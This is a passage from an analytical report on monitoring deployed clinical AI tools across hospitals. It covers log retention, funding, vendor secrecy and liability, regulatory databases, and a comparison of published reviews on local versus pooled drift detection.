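The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That is much longer than the 30-day limit that caused the FAMOS team to lose its Glasgow data, but it is still too short for a small hospital. A hospital that sees 10 bleeds a month needs about seven months of cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so if it deleted its logs after six months, it would lose the first cases before it had enough for the test. Comparing this year with last year requires keeping logs for far longer.

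The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. A hospital can satisfy both by keeping monthly counts by scanner and software version indefinitely and deleting the detailed logs on a fixed schedule. It would then have a long baseline, but couldn't recalculate old figures if it later found that its labels were wrong.

### Who pays and who benefits

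US insurers rarely pay for monitoring, so Price points out that poorer hospitals may not be able to afford it and richer ones may have little reason to do it. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney-disease AI at a new site and fit it into the hospital's workflow, compared with over $215,000 to develop it from scratch. The $90,000 includes workflow integration, which isn't a monitoring cost. Even so, a hospital with ten products could hardly pay that much for each, and Assess-AI's highest fee, $12,500, is much lower.

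Monitoring also benefits hospitals that don't pay for it. In the earlier example of a fault at 20 hospitals, the hospitals missed about 140 extra bleeds before all of them had an alarm when they tested separately, and about 7 with a pooled test. The pooled test therefore prevented fewer than 7 missed bleeds per hospital. If one hospital paid to build it, 95% of the benefit would go to patients elsewhere. Hospitals are therefore likely to spend too little on shared monitoring unless someone else contributes.

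Price suggests two sources of money. If the FDA required more monitoring after sale, hospitals and manufacturers would have to build the reporting systems anyway, and could add other useful data at little extra cost. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, could also pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share performance figures. It already ties payments to hospitals' readmission rates. Price thinks the condition would avoid the constitutional objection that the government was seizing trade secrets, because it would apply only to future payments. A federated network could meet the condition as well as a registry could, since Medicare would need only figures, not patients' records. But hospitals would have an incentive to report good figures, so Medicare would need some way to check them.

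Public money has so far gone more readily to research than to monitoring. In November 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H awarded up to $42 million to Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Utah for HARBOR, a platform for AI research on images that never leave the hospitals (Bruce, 2026, *Boston Children’s, U of Utah land up to $42M*). The full amount would cover more than 3,000 of Assess-AI's highest fees. HARBOR's connections to the hospitals might later carry monitoring results too, which would be a cheap way to start a federated monitoring network, but nobody has funded that yet.

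Money alone won't supply the staff needed to oversee AI. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, may lack them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), a national survey, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals with higher profits and those in larger health systems were more likely to test. The survey asked about any local evaluation, so the share that monitors continuously must be lower.

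Hospitals that don't test their AI have the most to gain from a scheme that does the testing for them, either a registry or federated software that a coordinator or vendor runs remotely.

### Contracts, liability and secrecy

A vendor's contract may limit what a hospital can reveal. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, a kind of clause that database companies have used since the 1980s. Few medical AI contracts are public, so it is hard to know how often they include one. US rules under the 21st Century Cures Act prohibit makers of certified health-record software from stopping customers discussing its problems, but they don't cover a company that sells only an imaging AI. A ban on publishing test results would affect federated monitoring at least as much as a registry, because performance figures are what hospitals in a federation share. Hospitals have the most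 bargaining power before they buy, and could insist then on the right to share results with a named registry or network.

Both kinds of monitoring now keep vendors' figures fairly private. Neither Assess-AI nor FAMOS lets a hospital that is choosing between two haemorrhage detectors look up which one has done better in practice. Price calls it "deeply unhelpful" to treat information about AI performance as property that its owner can keep secret. Companies might reply that competitors would learn from their results without paying. Price answers that much of this knowledge comes from hospitals, which want the AI to work for their own patients and would look for improvements anyway. This argument is convincing for hospitals but less so for vendors, since a company with a mediocre product has a clear interest in keeping its figures private.

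Epic, the largest US supplier of health record systems, pools de-identified records from its customers in a product called Cosmos, which predicts outcomes for similar patients. Only customers who contribute data can use it. Epic sets these terms, and Price worries that one company would collect most of the benefit. Hospitals evidently will share records when they get something in return, so monitoring schemes could give members better benchmarks than outsiders get.

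Outsiders may soon learn less about the AI inside health-record software. A 2024 US rule requires the software's makers to disclose how they trained their models and how well the models perform, but in December 2025 the government proposed removing some of these requirements. According to ECRI, the proposal would cut more than half of the certification criteria for health software, including those on clinical decision support. Hospitals would then have one fewer source for a monitoring baseline.

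Hospitals also fear that monitoring will create evidence against them. Suppose a dashboard shows in March that an AI's sensitivity has dropped, the AI misses a bleed in May, and the hospital switches it off in June. If the patient sues, the dashboard proves that the hospital could have known about the problem. A hospital that didn't monitor the AI would have no such record, though a lawyer could argue that it should have. Keeping the data at the hospital makes little difference, because a coordinator still holds a copy of the sensitivity figure.

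Under a 2005 US patient safety act, hospitals can send safety analyses to a registered organisation, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain them. The protection doesn't cover medical records or reports that the FDA requires. Price expects disclosure rules to make AI safer, since manufacturers and hospitals are already liable for unsafe systems. But a rule that required hospitals to share their findings without requiring them to monitor would reward those that didn't monitor, so a duty to disclose would have to come with a duty to monitor.

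### Twenty databases that don't connect

A hospital that finds a fault will want to know whether regulators have heard of it before. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most didn't mark which devices contained AI. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, and the same product could have different names in different countries. The UK's public register didn't give device names. Ong and colleagues compare using these databases to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but will miss smaller things.

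The paper proposes that each regulator first improve its own database, with common identifiers and a minimum set of public facts about every device. Regulators would then link the databases so that one query could run across all of them while each country kept its own data. Finally, software would search the linked data for signs of falling performance. This is federated monitoring in which regulators, rather than hospitals, hold the data. Two of the paper's authors work for Hardian Health, which is developing a product that combines several regulators' data, so they know the problem well and have a commercial interest in it.

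Ong and colleagues leave open who should run such a system. Regulators have the legal authority but often lack the staff, and some have lost funding. Professional bodies like the American College of Radiology cover one specialty in one country, and companies can charge for access or close. Joining would be voluntary, so a regulator with poor data could stay out. Linking the databases wouldn't improve the reports inside them, which is why the plan starts with the national databases. Most US results from a search of all 20 for drift in a haemorrhage detector would still be reports of a "malfunction".

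## How published reviews weigh the choice

Most researchers who have reviewed AI monitoring leave open whether to test AI across hospitals together or at each one separately. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) give the clearest answer in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a commentary from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They argue that the level of monitoring should depend on what the AI is for.

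### A rule based on purpose

Some models are used to compare hospitals. A readmission model, for example, predicts how many of a hospital's patients should return within 30 days, and a hospital with fewer returns than predicted appears to give better care. Davis and colleagues would have one central body maintain such models at the largest relevant scope, such as a region or a country. If every hospital is compared using the same model, the gap between a hospital's predicted and actual results gives it some information about its own care.

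Models that guide the treatment of individual patients need good calibration at the hospital that uses them, so Davis and colleagues recommend monitoring and updating them more locally.

"Level" here means the group of patients on whom a model is measured and kept accurate, not where the records are stored. The usual benchmarking figure, the O:E ratio, is the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model. It needs only two totals from each hospital, so a federated network could maintain a national benchmark. A central registry could likewise recalibrate a model for each hospital. The rule helps in choosing the test and the reference, but it doesn't settle whether to pool the records.

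It is also an argument, not a finding. They describe best practice on this point as "well-defined", yet their list of gaps includes guidance on matching monitoring to a tool's use. They report no trial in which the wrong level of monitoring caused harm.

### What Vanderbilt saw when it extended a tool

The commentary includes data on two models that were running at Vanderbilt. Most studies of drift use research datasets, but Davis and colleagues matched patients' later outcomes with the predictions that the hospital's record system had stored as it made them.

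One model, VSAIL, estimates the risk that a patient will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. Vanderbilt trained it on its own patients and shows the result to staff when a patient arrives. The team tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. The number rose abruptly in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136, so the share of flagged patients who were true cases dropped from about 5% to 0.7%.

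This happened because the hospital had begun applying VSAIL to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group the median was 22, so the model was working about as well as before. These medians imply that the original patients made up at most about a sixth of those flagged after the change.

A registry that received only the monthly figure would have recorded a sevenfold deterioration. Vanderbilt's staff knew about the extension and which patients to separate out. A coordinator could have separated them too if the records or counts had shown each patient's group, but somebody would have had to ask for that breakdown. The remedy was also local, because it depends on how much staff time a clinic has, which a national body can't easily judge. Davis and colleagues think that screening 136 people per case may still be worthwhile, but the team has to weigh the benefit against the resources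 required and may need to look separately at particular clinics.

### One tool with two uses

The rule is harder to apply to LACE+, a published readmission model from Ontario that Vanderbilt also monitors and uses for benchmarking. Its O:E ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. Davis and colleagues say that, depending on how the model is used, this could mean that better care is reducing readmissions or that the model is losing calibration.

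Suppose a hospital uses a model like this both to compare itself with other hospitals and to phone every discharged patient whose predicted risk is above 15%. The model predicts 1,200 readmissions among 10,000 discharges, and 1,080 occur, so the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions is 0.9.

The model should stay unchanged as a benchmark. If the hospital scaled its predictions down by a tenth, the expected number would become 1,080, the ratio would return to 1, and the comparison would no longer show the improvement. For the phone calls, though, the model now overstates risk. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% has an actual risk of about 13.5%, so the hospital is phoning people whose actual risk is below its cut-off.

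The rule therefore leads to opposite instructions for the same tool. The hospital can follow both if it keeps two versions of each prediction, the network's for the benchmark and a locally scaled one for the calls. So the rule works if hospitals apply it separately to each use of a tool. The hospital needs a licence that permits local recalibration, which commercial products may not offer, and staff have to know which version they are looking at.

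This situation is probably common. The American College of Surgeons' quality programme, NSQIP, compares hospitals' surgical results, and its online calculator estimates a single patient's risk. NSQIP updates its risk models twice a year, which Davis and colleagues say would reduce but not eliminate the need for local updating.

Two versions don't solve a problem that arises when the tool works. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% get a call, and the call cuts their real risk to 12%. Local monitoring will then show that the model overestimates risk. If the hospital recalibrates, the model will put these patients at 12%, they will no longer get a call, and their risk will go back up to 20%. Davis and colleagues warn that updating on such data can remove a useful signal. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a similar problem in sepsis, where early treatment prompted by a model can change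 patients' physiology, the tests doctors order, and how both relate to the outcome. A network could help if some member hospitals calculated the score without acting on it, because their patients would show what happens without the calls.

Vanderbilt's use of LACE+ doesn't quite fit the rule either. The hospital had calibrated the model to its own patients, so the ratio compares Vanderbilt with its past, not with other hospitals. That is reasonable if the hospital is the largest relevant scope, as it would be for an internal quality target.

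The LACE+ figures are also uncertain because Vanderbilt's records can miss patients who are readmitted to a different hospital. In the example above, if another 120 patients had been readmitted elsewhere, the true ratio would be 1 and there would have been no improvement. Separate totals from each hospital wouldn't correct this, because the second hospital may not know that it is seeing a readmission. Correcting it requires matching each patient's records across hospitals, which is a stronger reason for sharing case-level data than getting a larger sample.

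### Small hospitals and bought-in models

Davis and colleagues allow two practical exceptions to local monitoring of decision tools, one of which is for commercial models. They write that a hospital has "a right and duty" to monitor any model it uses, but the licence may forbid it to recalibrate or retrain the model. In that case the hospital still monitors locally, but it can only pause the tool, tell its clinicians and report the problem to the owner, who updates the model centrally for everyone.

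The other exception is the small hospital, whose figures vary so much by chance that drift is hard to see. They point such hospitals to published methods for calculating how many patients a validation needs, which will often show that the hospital has too few. They also suggest exploring health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals in a region share patients' records for treatment. These exchanges could support joint monitoring and updating. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* recommends regional imaging networks, which could do the same for radiology.

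The one-sentence suggestion doesn't specify whether the exchange would pool records or only results. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because a hospital monitors a decision tool locally to check that its predictions fit the hospital's own patients, and a regional figure describes the region's patients. As the power arithmetic showed, pooling mainly speeds up the detection of faults that many hospitals share. An exchange would therefore help a small hospital find out whether a vendor's update has gone wrong. It would help much less in finding out whether a tool suits the hospital's own patients, unless the exchange used partial pooling and the hospital still collected some labels of its own.

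### What the reviews of methods counted

Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) report the largest systematic search in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. They screened 13,329 records in any language and kept 39 sources. A third of these were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or put into use in a clinic.

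The reviewers sorted the methods by what each one measures. Accuracy measures such as sensitivity appeared in 27 sources, discrimination in 11, calibration in 6 and fairness in 3. They had no category for whether a method ran on one hospital's data or several, and reported no arguments about pooling or data sharing. This may be partly because they excluded any source that didn't name a metric or a statistical method, which would have removed most papers about governance. But they included the commentary by Davis and colleagues among their 39 sources, and its rule about levels doesn't appear in the results.

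Andersen and colleagues found only one guideline, from the Dutch health ministry. It gave limited advice on metrics and seemed to assume that hospitals can easily get the true diagnosis. They conclude that each institution has to choose its own strategy for now and that the resulting systems may differ widely. Such differences would hinder shared monitoring, because a coordinator can't combine one hospital's positive predictive value with another's AUC.

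A newer search with stricter criteria found even less direct evidence. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, looked for peer-reviewed empirical studies up to February 2026 and included 18. They left out preprints and regulators' databases, and some of the 18 studies concern readiness or governance instead of a live AI. The evidence from live use was limited, came mostly from high-income countries and leaned towards radiology. They found that monitoring was more useful when it was connected to a way of correcting the problem.

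Guan and colleagues survey methods for detecting, explaining and correcting a decline, but don't say how many studies they cover. They treat a comparison between two hospitals and a comparison between two periods as mathematically the same, because both test whether two samples come from one distribution. That is correct, but a difference between hospitals, unlike one between periods, needn't mean that anything has changed.

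They also observe that most studies use hospitals' private data. Each public collection of health records or medical images they list comes from a single institution, so a researcher who wants to compare pooled tests with site tests has to combine several, as Yu and colleagues did with chest X-rays. This may be one reason so few studies have made the comparison.

### Error rates and sample size

Dolin and colleagues go furthest on statistical power, arguing in a position paper that a monitor should come with stated limits on its false alarms and missed changes. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen, and they suggest saving effort by choosing which cases experts label.

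The reviews give no sample sizes for hospitals, but one of their conditions implies a minimum. The usual formulas for comparing proportions need at least five expected successes and five expected failures. If an AI finds 90% of bleeds, a hospital needs 50 bleeds to expect five misses, which takes five months at 10 bleeds a month.

Their notation marks whether each patient belongs to the period before or after deployment, but not which hospital treated them. This can cause false alarms if a registry uses the tests on pooled data. Suppose a registry starts with ten hospitals where an AI finds 90% of bleeds, then adds ten of the same size where the AI has always found 80%. Pooled sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, and a test of old data against new will eventually report a decline, although the AI's sensitivity has not changed at any hospital.

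One of the methods they describe, the permutation test, can avoid the false alarm with a small adjustment. The analyst measures the difference between the old and new cases, shuffles the "old" and "new" labels at random a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. If the analyst shuffles labels only within each hospital, cases from the ten new hospitals always keep the "new" label, so the five-point drop also appears in the shuffled data and triggers no alarm. For sensitivity, a coordinator can run the test from each hospital's counts of found and missed bleeds, without any patient's record.

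Rotalinti and colleagues set alarm limits without discussing sample size. They would judge a drift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm, and their diagram shows smooth lines crossing a warning limit and then an action limit. A small hospital's line would be jagged. If the hospital has 10 bleeds a month and its AI finds 90% of bleeds on average, the AI will miss two or more in 26% of months by chance. A hospital that acted whenever monthly sensitivity was 80% or lower would therefore act about three times a year when nothing was wrong.

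### Who should do the monitoring

Rotalinti and colleagues also give the firmest view on responsibility. They say emerging regulatory guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for monitoring and managing drift, while regulators check compliance through audits and surveillance rules. One instrument is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make to a model, how it will test them and how it will reverse a bad one. They don't say how a manufacturer should get the diagnoses it needs from hospitals.

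Davis and colleagues put the duty to monitor on the health system. The two positions are compatible if the hospital monitors the tool and can switch it off while the manufacturer repairs it. According to Guan and colleagues, the University of Michigan Hospital deactivated a sepsis alert in April 2020 after changes in its patients during the pandemic had set off spurious alarms. If the hospital had needed to wait for a national body to confirm the problem, the alerts would have kept running for longer.

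Radiologists have proposed the hospital's part in more detail. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, recommend "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people supervise the AI and step in when an alert requires it, instead of checking every result. The monitor tracks whether inputs and outputs stay stable and how far the AI's predictions have moved from a baseline taken at the start of deployment, neither of which requires a diagnosis. Estimates of the AI's uncertainty help determine which cases people should review first.

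Their example follows one scanner. A software update arrived in week 6, and the divergence score crossed its limit in week 7. In week 8 the team traced the cause, rolled back part of the system and paused the AI while fixing errors in image preparation. By week 10 the score was normal again. The example supports testing at the finest level that the data allow, since pooling would probably have diluted the change. The baseline is a weak point if the hospital is small, since a baseline built from a first batch of live cases was the least stable choice in the simulation by Rafael-Palou and colleagues.

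### Data protection as a reason to monitor

Five reviews cover monitoring without focusing on radiology or implementation, and none of them weighs patients' privacy against the benefits of sharing data. Neither Davis and colleagues nor Andersen and colleagues discuss this trade-off. Guan and colleagues want future monitors to include privacy detectors, much as they would include checks for bias. Dolin and colleagues treat privacy law as a cause of drift, because a new rule may stop a model from using a feature it relies on.

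Rotalinti and colleagues present data protection law as a reason to monitor AI. UK law requires an organisation to use personal data fairly and keep its AI statistically accurate, so an AI that drifts until it disadvantages one group of patients may breach the law even if no record has leaked. On this reading, data protection officers, who usually object to sharing in this debate, also have a reason to ask how a hospital would know that its AI had become inaccurate. A hospital too small to find out alone would have a legal motive to join a network.

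### No figure for the trade-off

No review in the table quantifies how much a hospital's detection improves when it shares more data, or how much privacy its patients lose. Dolin and colleagues come closest. They suggest that monitoring schemes lie along a frontier that trades off control of false alarms, speed of detection, the number of labels and the detail on patient groups. They don't calculate the frontier, and it doesn't include privacy or the location of the data. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the federated trial at two NHS trusts by Luis and colleagues came out after all the reviews.

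| Review | Preferred level | Treatment of privacy | Treatment of power | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Largest relevant scope for benchmarking; local for decision support | None | Warns that small samples hide drift; suggests joint monitoring; no figures | Two models at one medical centre |
| Andersen and colleagues | None; institutions choose for themselves | None | Raises the question; one source calculates sample sizes | 39 sources, nine of them with clinical testing or use |
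| Guan and colleagues | None | Something for future monitors to check | Notes that one detection method needs more training data | Survey with no study count |
| Dolin and colleagues | None | Privacy rules as a cause of drift | Main subject; no sample sizes for hospitals | Position paper built on statistical theory |
| Rotalinti and colleagues | None stated; manufacturer has primary responsibility | Data protection law as a duty to keep AI fair and accurate | None | Expert consensus with no study count |
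| Venugopal and colleagues | None in the abstract; the example tests one scanner | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | Worked example and 54 references |
| El Arab and colleagues | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | 18 studies |
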